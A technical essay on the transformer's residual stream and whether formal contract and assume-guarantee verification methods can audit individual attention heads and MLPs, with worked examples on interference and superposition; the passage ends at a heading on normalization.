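# The transformer's shared residual stream and the auditing of components by contract

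## How the parts of a transformer share one vector

A transformer, the dominant design behind today's AI assistants, is a neural network that takes in a sequence of text fragments and, at each place in the sequence, computes a score for every fragment that could come next. It alternates between attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another, and feed-forward layers, which transform the information at a single place. For each fragment, the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) that researchers call the residual stream. Every attention head and feed-forward layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back into it.

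Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour from its internal computations, have used this arrangement to trace particular behaviours to parts of the network. Engineers who certify a large system want more than that, and often check each part against a contract, which states what the part may assume about its surroundings and what it must deliver in return. This procedure relies on the parts having few, known connections. In a transformer, every part connects to the shared vector, so it is an open question how much of the procedure still works.

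### One forward pass

A forward pass is a single run of the computation from text to scores. It starts from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in an embedding table. In GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still study, this vector has 768 entries, and the model adds to it a second vector that encodes the token's position (Wang, *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, 2026). Many newer models supply the position inside the attention computation instead.

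The vectors then go through a stack of blocks with the same structure. Each block has an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, usually called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron).

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. At each position a head multiplies the stream by three matrices to get three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. The head averages the values with those weights, then multiplies the average by an output matrix, which brings it back to the full length of the stream. If $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$, and $A_{t,j}$ is the weight that the head at position $t$ gives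 to position $j$, the head adds

$$W_O \sum_{j \le t} A_{t,j}\, W_V\, x_j$$

to the stream at position $t$, where $W_V$ is the value matrix and $W_O$ the output matrix. Heads are the only parts of the model that move information between positions.

The MLP works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has entries. Nelson Elhage, a software engineer who joined Anthropic's interpretability team, breaks each neuron's work into three steps in *Transformers for software engineers*. The neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its own input vector, passes that number through a nonlinear function, and scales its output vector by the result. A common choice of function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The layer then adds the sum of its neurons' scaled output vectors to the stream.

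After the last block, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. To generate text, the system picks a token, appends it to the input and repeats the pass. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*.

In the largest version of GPT-3, whose dimensions Elhage uses in the essay, the residual stream is a vector of 12,288 numbers at each token position. The model has 96 blocks, each with 96 heads and 49,152 neurons, so a total of 9,216 heads and about 4.7 million neurons share the vector at each position.

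### The stream as a running sum

No step in the pass overwrites the vector; each one adds to it. The stream at any depth is therefore the original embedding plus everything that the components have written so far. Let $h_0$ be the embedding at the start, $h_{k-1}$ the stream as it enters block $k$, and $h'_k$ the stream between that block's attention layer and its MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, unroll the blocks into a single line. With the normalization steps put back in, it reads

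$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \Big( \mathrm{Attn}_k(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{k-1})) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(\mathrm{Norm}(h'_k)) \Big).$$

Both terms in the bracket are themselves sums. The attention term is a sum over heads, although textbooks make the layer look like a single unit by joining the results of all heads end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this gives exactly the same result as multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and adding the products. The MLP term is a sum over neurons, plus a constant. *Weight Patching* (2026) can therefore treat heads and single neurons alike, as units that each make an additive update in the same space.

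Normalization rescales a vector so that its entries stay within a manageable range. In its classic form it subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. Its place in the block has moved over the years. Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, distinguish three arrangements:

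- Early transformers normalized the stream itself after every addition (Post-LN). The plain sum above does not hold for them, since each step rescales everything already there.
- The later standard normalizes the input to each attention layer and MLP and leaves the stream alone (Pre-LN). This is the arrangement in the equation.
- Some recent models, among them Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, normalize both the input and the output of each layer (Peri-LN). The stream remains a sum, but a sum of normalized layer outputs.

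Much of the literature omits normalization from the notation because most of it can be folded into the neighbouring weights. The exception is a scaling factor that depends on the whole vector, and a description of a head's interface has to account for it.

In most current models, the MLP reads the stream after the attention layer has added to it. In a few, such as Google's PaLM, the two run in parallel and read the same vector. In both designs, each adds its output to the running sum.

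### No component addresses another

A head in block 3 affects a neuron in block 30 indirectly, by adding a vector to the residual stream. The neuron takes a dot product with whatever the stream contains at that block. Liang and colleagues state as a proposition that, in a standard transformer with normalization at the inputs, the residual stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. The proposition does not cover architectures that add other routes, such as models that share keys and values between layers or keep several streams.

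The idea of the stream as a communication channel goes back to a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues. They credit earlier networks for the additive shortcuts between layers and contribute a way of looking at them. In their description, the stream does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it, reading by linear projection and writing by addition. Much of the later work on circuits builds on that description. Elhage and colleagues worked mainly with toy models that had one or two layers and no MLPs, so the paper is better evidence for the algebra, which applies to models of any size, than for how large models use the channel.

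This arrangement has consequences that would trouble a designer of modular systems. A write stays in the stream for the rest of the pass, and any later component can read, transform or amplify it, as *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) points out in explaining how a signal from one component travels downstream. Later components also cannot retrieve an earlier output separately. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the example of layer 30, which cannot look up the output of layer 3 because it has access only to the sum that includes it. A later component can also cancel an earlier write by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues found hints of this in neurons whose input and output vectors point in nearly opposite directions, so that each subtracts roughly what it reads.

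The stream holds information in directions, not in particular entries of the vector. Rotating the whole space, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Entry 412 therefore has no particular meaning, and an auditor cannot reserve a range of entries for one component the way an operating system reserves a range of memory for one program.

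### Reading and writing in three dimensions

A stream with three entries is enough to show the mechanism. Leave normalization aside, and suppose the embedding of some token is $(2, 0, 1)$. A head in the first block writes $(0, 3, 0)$. The stream is now

$$(2, 0, 1) + (0, 3, 0) = (2, 3, 1).$$

A few blocks later, with nothing else added in between, a neuron reads the stream. Its input vector is $(0, 1, -1)$, so it computes

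$$0 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 3 - 1 \cdot 1 = 2.$$

The head contributed 3 to this and the embedding contributed −1. ReLU leaves the total of 2 unchanged. If the neuron's output vector is $(1, 0, 1)$, the neuron writes $(2, 0, 2)$ and the stream becomes $(4, 3, 3)$.

The head influences the neuron because the direction it writes in overlaps with the direction the neuron reads from, even though neither component's weights refer to the other. If the head had written $(0, 3, 3)$ instead, a larger vector, its contribution to the neuron's dot product would have been $3 - 3 = 0$. Wang states the general rule that an earlier component can influence a later one precisely when the directions it writes to line up with the directions the later one reads from.

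The rule both helps and hinders an audit. Components can share the stream without disturbing one another if they use directions at right angles. Elhage and colleagues thought this quite feasible for heads, which often work in only 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that may have thousands. But the neuron in the example receives only the total of the contributions. Any third component that writes along $(0, 1, -1)$ changes that total, and the neuron cannot separate the contributions.

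Room in the stream is also limited, because a space of 768 dimensions has at most 768 directions at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues calculated that, at the middle of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers.

A feature is a direction, or some other geometric structure, in a model's internal vectors that corresponds to a recognizable concept. Models are thought to store more features in the stream than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions are then only nearly at right angles, so reading one feature picks up a little of others. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, as superposition would predict, but this can also happen when there are enough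 neurons for every feature.

The crowding is visible in a small trained model. For *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Anthropic researchers trained a one-layer transformer with a stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raised the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The researchers attribute this connection to compression, because there would be no reason for it if each pair of tokens had its own weight.

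### Circuits and the experiments that find them

A circuit is a small set of components, and the connections between them, that researchers consider responsible for one behaviour. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. Given A B C A B, it predicts C. In the two-layer model where Elhage and colleagues found it, one head copies information about each token into the stream at the next position, so the stream at C contains information about the B before it. At the second B, a head in the next layer uses that information to attend to C and raises C's score as the next token.

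Ablation is the simplest test of such a claim. The researcher replaces a component's output with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value from another input, then runs the rest of the forward pass as usual and measures how much the behaviour degrades.

Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves an internal value, then runs it on a second prompt and replaces the corresponding value with the saved one. If the output moves towards the answer for the first prompt, the patched component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

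The choice of prompts determines what a patch can reveal. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of a model completing a sentence about the Colosseum's location. Patching in values from the same sentence in Italian would show where the model stores the language of the prompt, while values from an English sentence about the Louvre would show which components handle the landmark. Ablation cannot make that distinction, because removing a component disturbs everything it carries at once. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared variants of patching, by then a standard technique, and found that changing the measure of success or the way of corrupting the prompt could lead to quite different interpretations of the same model. A list of responsible components therefore depends in part on how the experimenter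 looked for them.

Researchers have used these tools to trace a number of behaviours to a few components. Such a set of components, called a circuit, is necessary if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour while everything outside it runs on substitute values. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and that they typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour.

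Even a perfect score would show only which components produce the behaviour on the inputs tested. An auditor also needs to know what else can affect those components, and what else they can affect, through the vector that every part of the model reads and writes. Researchers can find and name components, but that leaves open whether an auditor can certify them one at a time.

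## What a contract audit requires of a component

Software engineers have long certified systems one part at a time, using theory that wasn't developed with neural networks in mind. In the late 1960s Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare showed how to prove that if one condition holds before a piece of code runs, another holds afterwards. Bertrand Meyer later suggested the word "contract" for such pairs of conditions, in connection with his programming language Eiffel, and Albert Benveniste and colleagues extended the idea from software to systems of any kind. Incer, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues recount this history in *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) and compare a contract to the datasheet of an electronic part.

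### Assumptions, guarantees and how they combine

A contract is a pair $(A, G)$. The assumption $A$ is a condition on the component's surroundings, and the guarantee $G$ is what the component must deliver when the assumption holds. An amplifier's datasheet might specify an output within 1 per cent of ten times the input, for inputs of up to half a volt. An amplifier that burns out at an input of two volts still satisfies that contract, because that input violates the assumption.

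Incer and colleagues make this exact by treating a component as a set of behaviours. A behaviour is one complete record of the values that all the system's variables take. A condition is also a set of behaviours, namely those in which it holds. A component $M$ satisfies the contract if every behaviour of $M$ that lies in $A$ also lies in $G$:

$$M \cap A \subseteq G.$$

Under this definition, any component satisfies a contract whose assumption no possible surroundings can meet. *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (Mazo, Compton and colleagues, 2024) calls such a contract incompatible. An auditor therefore has to check that the assumption can be met, as well as checking the component.

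When engineers connect two components, the combined system has only the behaviours that both components allow, $M_1 \cap M_2$. The basic assume-guarantee rule follows directly. Suppose $M_1$ ensures a property $P$ whenever $A$ holds, and $M_2$ ensures $A$:

$$M_1 \cap A \subseteq P \quad\text{and}\quad M_2 \subseteq A \quad\Longrightarrow\quad M_1 \cap M_2 \subseteq P.$$

This follows because any behaviour of the combined system is a behaviour of $M_2$, so $A$ holds in it. It is also a behaviour of $M_1$, which ensures $P$ whenever $A$ holds, so $P$ holds too. Nobody has to examine the inner workings of both components together.

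Contracts can be combined in the same way as components. Mazo and colleagues first widen each guarantee to include every behaviour in which the assumption fails, which does not change what satisfies the contract. The whole then guarantees what both parts guarantee, $G = G_1 \cap G_2$, and its assumption is

$$A = \neg G \cup (A_1 \cap A_2),$$

where $\neg$ stands for all behaviours outside a set. The whole needs both assumptions, but the term $\neg G$ waives whatever the parts secure for each other. If $M_2$ assumes nothing and its guarantee implies $A_1$, every behaviour outside $A_1$ is also outside $G_2$ and falls under the waiver. The combined assumption then covers all behaviours, so the system works in any surroundings.

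A contract refines another if it assumes no more and, wherever the other's assumption holds, guarantees no less. Any component that satisfies the refining contract can therefore replace one that satisfies the original. Incer and colleagues state that if the combination of the components' contracts refines the system's contract, then any components that satisfy their own contracts form a system that satisfies its contract. Engineers can therefore check whether the component contracts are sufficient for the system before anyone builds the components.

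### A neural network as one box

Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018), in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, apply the rule to an automatic emergency braking system. The property $P$ is that whenever the traffic light is red, the car's velocity reaches zero within three seconds. They divide the system into $M_1$, the braking controller together with the vehicle, and $M_2$, a neural network that classifies camera images of the light.

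The contract for $M_1$ is that whenever it receives the class "red", the velocity reaches zero within three seconds. Standard verification tools can check this without any information about the network. The network must also output "red" when the image shows a red light, but this requirement is much harder to state precisely. There is no agreed formal definition of a correct image classifier, and a small change to the pixels can make a network classify a red light as green.

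Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker contract. An algorithm groups training images that have the same label into clusters, each with a centre $c$ and a radius $r$. A solver then tries to prove that the network gives every image $x$ within that radius the same label as the centre:

$$|x - c| < r \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{label}(x) = \mathrm{label}(c).$$

The network's contract collects all the regions for which the solver succeeds.

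The braking system is a hypothetical example, but the researchers had tried the region analysis on networks for a drone collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. The solver proved 177 regions safe. In 125 of them it ruled out every wrong manoeuvre, and in the other 52 it ruled out only particular wrong ones. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and the proofs cover only parts of the input space. In the braking example, the proof of $P$ likewise holds only for images inside a proven region, so the researchers propose a monitor that detects other images while the car is driving and triggers a fail-safe action.

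They also report that the method's main difficulty is finding suitable assumptions and guarantees, typically by hand. Parts with circular dependencies need more elaborate rules, with proofs by induction over time. A transformer's forward pass has no circular dependencies, because each component reads only what earlier ones have written. In principle, an auditor could apply the simple rule block by block, from the embedding to the output.

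In the braking example, the whole network is one component, and its contract relates images to labels. Current proposals for much larger models also put the contract at the model's boundary. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend contracts for the interfaces around a foundation model, a general-purpose model such as a large language model. They consider it problematic to extend conventional verification to an entire foundation model because such models are large, stochastic and open-ended. Auditing a transformer by component would apply contracts inside the model, to individual heads and MLPs.

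### What engineers gain from local checks

A common way to prove a system safe is to find an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that implies safety. In a large system, every step of every part must preserve the condition, which tends to make it long and hard to find. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, split the system into components, each with its own contract, and look for a smaller invariant for each one. The local invariants, joined by "and", form an invariant for the whole system. One of their test cases was an industrial protocol from the database company MongoDB, for which no existing automatic method could find an invariant. They found one semi-automatically by splitting the protocol into components.

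Local checks also make it easier to replace a part. Zheng and colleagues point out that engineers who update a learned component need not verify the whole system again if they can show that the new version meets the same externally visible obligations. Developers often retrain and adjust language models, so an audit that stayed valid through such changes would be much more useful than one that had to be repeated for each version.

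Contracts also establish what is at fault when a system fails. If the system's contracts fit together, either some part broke its guarantee while its assumption held, or the system's surroundings violated an assumption. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) treats this as a central use of contracts in industries such as carmaking, where one company assembles parts from many suppliers. It traces many failures in such supply chains to incomplete descriptions of the conditions in which a part will operate, such as missing information about interference through shared resources.

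A transformer's heads and MLPs all read from and write to one vector, the residual stream. Dardik and Kang define the combination of two components only when the components share no state variables, so their method would not apply to heads and MLPs. Programmers, however, have long had to deal with parts that share memory.

### Modules with common data

In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas compared two ways of dividing a small program that produces an alphabetical index. In the first version, each module carried out one step of the processing, and the modules shared tables in memory. In the second, each module hid one design decision from the others. For instance, a single module contained the details of how lines of text were stored, and the other modules could access the text only by calling its functions. A change to the storage format affected every module in the first version and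 only one in the second. Parnas's principle, which he called information hiding, is that a module's interface should reveal as little as possible about decisions that may change.

A transformer is only partly modular by this standard. No other component can read a head's queries, keys or attention weights, but every later component can read its output.

Two years later, Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974), in *Structured design*, described what happens when modules share a data area, which they called a common environment. It couples every module that uses it to every other, whether or not their functions have anything to do with each other. If $M$ modules share $N$ data elements, there are

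$$N \cdot M(M-1)$$

paths along which an error or a change can spread. Three modules that share 25 variables already have 150 such paths.

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 MLP layers and a stream with 768 entries, so the formula gives about 18.6 million paths. The order of the forward pass rules out more than half of these, because a component can affect only later ones. The rest are possible paths, and the formula does not show how many of them carry information. The formula also counts entries, which are the wrong unit because the stream holds information in directions.

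Stevens and colleagues recommend dividing the shared area into smaller ones, each accessible only to the modules that need it. They warn that this works best at the design stage, because an existing program usually has too many interrelationships to be divided cleanly. A trained transformer is like an existing program in this respect.

Counting at the level of the whole data area can also exaggerate the problem. In *Fine-Grain Analysis of Common Coupling*, Feitelson, Adeshiyan and colleagues consider a large data structure with several fields. If one module uses only one field and another uses only a different field, the two share nothing, but an analysis of the whole structure would report that they do. Feitelson and colleagues call this false common coupling. They also distinguish modules that change a value from modules that only use it, because a value with a single writer is much less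 troublesome than one with many.

In the residual stream, a direction is the counterpart of a field. Two heads that write to the same vector, but in directions that no later component reads together, are coupled only in this false sense. A finer analysis can still find real coupling, though. When Feitelson and colleagues re-examined Linux field by field, they largely agreed with earlier researchers, who had treated whole structures as units, that the core of the system was vulnerable to changes in peripheral modules.

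### Stating how much interference a part tolerates

Shared memory is hardest to reason about when several threads, sequences of instructions that run at the same time, can change it at any moment. In the 1980s, Cliff Jones developed a contract method for this case, called rely-guarantee reasoning. Hayes, Meinicke and Jones (2025), in *Reasoning about concurrent loops and recursion with rely-guarantee rules*, give a current version with machine-checked proofs. They start from the standard rule for proving a loop correct and list how it fails when other threads can change shared variables. For example, another thread may falsify the condition the loop is supposed to preserve, or change a variable just after the loop has tested it.

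Jones solved this by adding two conditions to each thread's specification. The rely condition describes the changes to shared memory that the thread can tolerate from other threads. The guarantee condition limits the changes that the thread makes. The specifications are compatible if each thread's guarantee implies the rely condition of every thread that runs alongside it.

Suppose a thread relies on other threads never lowering a shared counter $x$. If it reads the value 5, it can conclude that $x$ will still be at least 5 a moment later, but not exactly 5, because the changes it tolerates may raise $x$ but never lower it. A second thread that only adds to the counter can safely run alongside it, but a third that sometimes resets the counter to zero cannot. We can detect this conflict by comparing the third thread's guarantee with the first thread's rely condition, without analyzing how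 the two might interleave.

Vafeiadis and Parkinson (2007), in *A marriage of rely/guarantee and separation logic*, state the general rule for two threads. Let $R$ be the changes that may come from outside the pair, and let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the changes that the first and second threads may make, respectively. The first thread must tolerate $R \cup G_2$ and the second $R \cup G_1$. The pair then tolerates $R$ and makes only changes in $G_1 \cup G_2$.

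Rely conditions can be very short. In *Practical Rely/Guarantee Verification of an Efficient Lock for seL4 on Multicore Architectures* (2024), a thread relies on one fact about a shared resource $x$: no other thread changes $x$ while the first thread holds the lock. The condition does not mention how many other threads there are or what they do. However, someone must still check it against every change those threads make, even changes that obviously don't affect $x$. Vafeiadis and Parkinson call the specification of interference global for this reason.

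### Owning part of the state

Separation logic avoids that global check where it can by giving each thread its own part of memory. In ordinary Hoare logic, a specification that mentions only $x$ leaves open what happens to every other variable. For example, a program that sets $y$ to 5 can satisfy a specification whose precondition and postcondition are both $x = 4$. To rule out such unmentioned changes, a specification needs a frame condition, which lists what the component leaves unchanged. In Dardik and Kang's protocol models, each action ends with a list of any variables it does not change.

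In separation logic a specification describes only the memory that a piece of code uses, and the logic supplies the frame condition automatically. The formula $P * R$ means that memory splits into two non-overlapping parts, with $P$ true of one and $R$ true of the other. The frame rule allows the following step, where the expression above the line is the check on the component alone:

$$\frac{\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}}{\{P * R\}\; C\; \{Q * R\}}$$

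If the code $C$ turns a state where $P$ holds into one where $Q$ holds, it still does so when there is separate memory described by $R$, and $R$ remains true. Vafeiadis and Parkinson illustrate the benefit with a program that sorts an array by splitting it in two and sorting both halves at once. In separation logic, the proof for each half need not refer to the other. With rely and guarantee conditions, the proof for each half must include explicit conditions that this half changes only its own elements and that the other half does not change them.

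Most real programs need both methods. Vafeiadis and Parkinson combine them by dividing the state into a private part for each thread and a shared part, for which the specification lists the interference each thread can tolerate. The boundary can move while the program runs. For example, when a thread takes a lock, it gains sole use of the data the lock protects.

Components that share state can therefore still have contracts, provided that someone can specify which part of the state each one owns or how much interference it tolerates. A transformer's weights already establish some ownership. Each head in GPT-2 small can write only within a subspace of at most 64 dimensions, so it leaves the stream unchanged in every direction orthogonal to that subspace. This is a frame condition that an auditor can read off the weights and include in the head's interface. But the stream's 768 dimensions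 have room for only 12 mutually orthogonal subspaces of 64 dimensions, and the model has 144 heads, so they cannot all have separate subspaces, even if the embedding and the MLPs needed none. For much of what ownership does not cover, an auditor would have to state how much interference each component tolerates.

### The argument against auditing a transformer by contract

The case against the method can now be set out in steps:

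1. A contract is useful only if its assumption is short and an auditor can check it.
2. Each component's input is the sum of the embedding and all earlier writes.
3. The assumption in a component's contract therefore concerns everything upstream.
4. Local checks therefore do not add up to a check of the whole model.

Step 3 is the most open to doubt because it infers what the contract must mention from how the input is produced, and the two can differ. In rely-guarantee reasoning, for example, a thread's contract can assume that no other thread lowers a counter, and it doesn't need to list those threads. The demand for short, checkable assumptions, by contrast, matches engineers' experience, although automated search for assumptions may relax it somewhat. The claim about sums is arithmetic for models that normalize only the inputs to their layers.

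The neuron from the three-dimensional example reads the stream along $u = (0, 1, -1)$. Suppose that it does its job as long as unrelated writes shift its reading by no more than 0.5. If $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are those writes, its assumption is

$$\left| \sum_{i=1}^{n} u \cdot w_i \right| \le 0.5.$$

The condition concerns one number, and even a thousand upstream components would not make it longer to state. A monitor could check it during a forward pass if someone had already identified which writes are unrelated to the neuron's function.

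To prove that the condition always holds, an auditor needs a guarantee about each upstream component's writes along $u$, and together these guarantees must imply the assumption. Such checks can be combined, contrary to step 4, but the limits on each component may be tight. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, a neuron in the last block has roughly 150 heads and MLP layers upstream. If they share the tolerance equally, each may contribute at most about 0.003. If their contributions varied independently around zero, a typical size of 0.04 each would usually be small enough, because many would cancel. A worst-case proof cannot assume this cancellation.

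The scaling factor in normalization depends on the whole vector, so even a write at right angles to $u$ has some effect on the reading. The contract's assumption would therefore need a second clause requiring this factor to stay within a range.

Superposition is the best support for step 3. If features overlap in the stream, the total along $u$ depends on which of them the input activates. An assumption about $u$ could then be simple enough to state in one line and still fail on some inputs, because components unrelated to the neuron's task make small contributions along $u$.

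## Writing down the interface of an attention head

To write a contract for one of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, an auditor first needs the head's interface, which is a full list of the ways the head and the other components can affect each other. The auditor can read part of this list from the head's own weights, and that part is shorter than the width of the stream suggests. The remaining entries depend on other components or on the text, and some have no fixed content.

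### Three reads and one write

As Wang explains, each of the head's four weight matrices has 768 × 64 entries, so each read and each write uses at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions.

| Route | Function | Position in the text | Dimensions of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, $W_Q$ | reads the numbers that the head compares with the keys | current | at most 64 |
| Key, $W_K$ | reads the numbers that the head compares with the query | current and all earlier | at most 64 |
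| Value, $W_V$ | reads the content that the head copies | current and all earlier | at most 64 |
| Output, $W_O$ | adds the copied content to the stream | current | at most 64 |

Together the three reads cover at most 192 dimensions of the stream at any position, so at least 576 have no effect on the head except through normalization. The head's output leaves at least 704 dimensions unchanged. In practice, the head often effectively reads and writes even fewer dimensions, because a trained matrix tends to amplify a few directions and shrink the others. Wang notes that the effective rank, a count of the directions that matter in practice, is often far below 64.

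The reads also fall into two groups. Elhage and colleagues observe that where a head moves information from is separable from what information it moves. An unwanted write that reaches the query or the keys can make the head copy from the wrong position, and one that reaches the values can corrupt what it copies from the right position.

The effect on the positions is harder to describe than interference with a neuron. Let $x_t$ be the stream at the current position and $x_j$ the stream at an earlier one. Leaving out biases and normalization, the attention score is

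$$s_{t,j} = \frac{(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{8},$$

where 8 is the square root of the head's width. Now split each stream vector into a part $b$ that the head's function depends on and an unrelated write $w$. The score becomes a sum of four terms:

$$8\,s_{t,j} = W_Q b_t\cdot W_K b_j + W_Q b_t\cdot W_K w_j + W_Q w_t\cdot W_K b_j + W_Q w_t\cdot W_K w_j.$$

The first term is the intended score. In the others, the write enters through the key, the query, or both. Wang shows that the term with both is not an independent route, since it disappears if the weights block the write from either the key or the query.

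A neuron's contract can limit interference by capping one number, the total interference along the neuron's input direction. But a head computes a score for each pair of positions, so a text of 100 tokens has 5,050 scores. The expansion also shows that the effect of $w_j$ depends on the current query. The same write can barely change the score for one query and change it a lot for another, so an auditor needs to know how large the queries get before setting a limit on the write.

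### Why heads cannot each own part of the stream

The residual stream is too small for every head to write to dimensions that no other component uses, which would be the simplest protection against interference. At full rank, the 144 heads would need 9,216 dimensions, twelve times as many as the stream has. Dividing the stream equally would leave each head with five.

Low effective ranks reduce the shortage, and a head that needed only five directions would fit into its share. But if every head did, the heads would still use nearly the whole stream, and GPT-2 small also has 36,864 neurons, each writing along its own direction. The embedding and unembedding matrices are a smaller problem, because Elhage and colleagues found that in models with wide streams they mostly use a fairly small fraction of the dimensions.

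Exclusive ownership is stricter than an audit needs, however, because overlap can do harm only when unrelated writes are in the stream at the same time. A model could therefore reuse directions if a later component reads and clears what one head wrote before another head writes to them. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* provides evidence of such clearing in trained models, identifying heads and MLPs that remove information used only by the early layers.

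Reuse saves space in the residual stream but complicates the contracts of the heads that share it. The later head's contract must include the assumption that the space has been cleared, so it depends on a component that is otherwise unrelated to the head. The earlier head's contract can no longer guarantee delivery, because the head's output lasts only until another component cancels it. Programmers have the same problem with memory that any function may free.

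Two heads could also share directions if they were never active on the same text. An auditor can't establish this from the weights, only from samples of text, so the contract would have to specify the kind of text it covers.

### How much noise a reader receives

Without ownership, a component has to tolerate some overlap. The amount depends heavily on whether the unwanted contributions cancel.

Take a stream with 4,096 dimensions, and a component that reads along a unit vector $u$ and needs a signal of size 1. Suppose that a thousand other components each write a vector of length 1 in a random direction. The overlap of one such write with $u$ averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$. Independent contributions partly cancel, and the typical size of their sum is

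$$\sqrt{1000}\times\frac{1}{64} \approx 0.49.$$

If each write overlaps by the same 1/64 but all have the same sign, the sum is

$$1000\times\frac{1}{64} \approx 15.6.$$

The noise is half the size of the signal in one case and more than fifteen times its size in the other, though both cases have the same number of writes of the same length.

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact distribution of the interference on one reader, assuming that the features have random directions and that every set of $k$ features is equally likely to be active. When $k$ features are active in a stream of $d$ dimensions, the interference has a size of about $\sqrt{k/d}$.

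A statistical contract relies on cancellation between writes. It allows the interference to exceed the reader's tolerance on a small share of inputs from a stated distribution. If the tolerance is 0.5 and a thousand writes are active, the interference would exceed it on about three inputs in ten, making the contract useless. For a failure rate of one in a million, only about 40 of these writes could be active at once.

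A worst-case contract has to hold for every combination of writes that could occur. If the model stores a million features in random directions and any of them can be active together, the eight or so that overlap most with $u$ are enough to exceed the tolerance.

An attacker may look for such combinations. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains that networks can learn negative biases, constants that suppress small spurious activations, but that this protection works only while the total interference stays bounded. An attacker can alter the input so that many interfering features become slightly active and their small contributions add up. The paper credits earlier work on toy models with demonstrating this attack. A statistical contract does not protect against it, because the attacker's inputs do not come from the distribution on which the auditor measured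 failures.

A statistical contract also needs a precise definition of failure. Li and colleagues consider readers that check, for every pair of features, whether both are active. A designer might require the expected number of wrong answers to approach zero, or the probability that all answers are right to approach one. Meeting the first requirement can take a wider stream. Because the readers share their inputs, a rare unlucky draw can produce many errors at once, which raises the expected number of errors considerably but counts as only one failure of the whole system.

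For $m$ features with $k$ active, where $k$ is much smaller than $m$, the necessary width is about $16\,k\ln m$ under the requirement on the expected number and $8\,k\ln m$ under the requirement on all answers, if each reader's threshold lies midway between the scores for one and two active features. With the best threshold, these widths fall to $4\,k\ln m$ and $2\,k\ln m$. The differences are smaller at realistic sizes. For a million features and a width of 4,096, the full leading-order formulas give a maximum of about 15 to 24 active features, depending on the requirement and the threshold.

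Limited overlap can also be a design rule. *Circuits in Superposition 2* describes a construction that packs many small networks, which the post calls circuits, into a larger one with too few neurons to give each circuit its own. It represents each circuit neuron by several neurons of the large network and ensures that no two circuit neurons from different circuits share more than one of these. Let $T$ be the number of circuits, $d$ the width of each, $D$ the width of the large network and $z$ the number of circuits active at once. The typical error stays small if

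$$\frac{z\,T d^2}{D^2}$$

is small. To keep the error small for every circuit on every input, the same must hold for

$$\frac{z^2\,T\log T\; d^2}{D^2}.$$

For a large network with 4,096 neurons per layer and ten active circuits of width 8, the limit is about 26,000 circuits for typical errors and 2,600 for all errors, ignoring constants and the logarithm. The construction requires that the number of active circuits be capped and that inactive circuits not respond to small disturbances. Its networks have no residual stream, so the formulas do not transfer directly to a transformer, but both conditions would be natural clauses in a head's contract.

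Features in language models do not have random directions or become active at random. Training could place features that often occur together at right angles, which would reduce the noise, or give related features similar directions, which would increase it. The best direct evidence comes from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which expanded a one-layer transformer into explicit connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, then removed the 70 per cent with the least effect on its predictions. The prediction loss rose by only 0.01 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). The connections with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful, and their effects were ten times as large as those of any harmful connection.

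On ordinary text, this model's interference is mostly too weak to matter, which favours a statistical contract. But the interface is still long. The expansion turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections, and removing 70 per cent of them left around 100 million.

### Coupling through normalization

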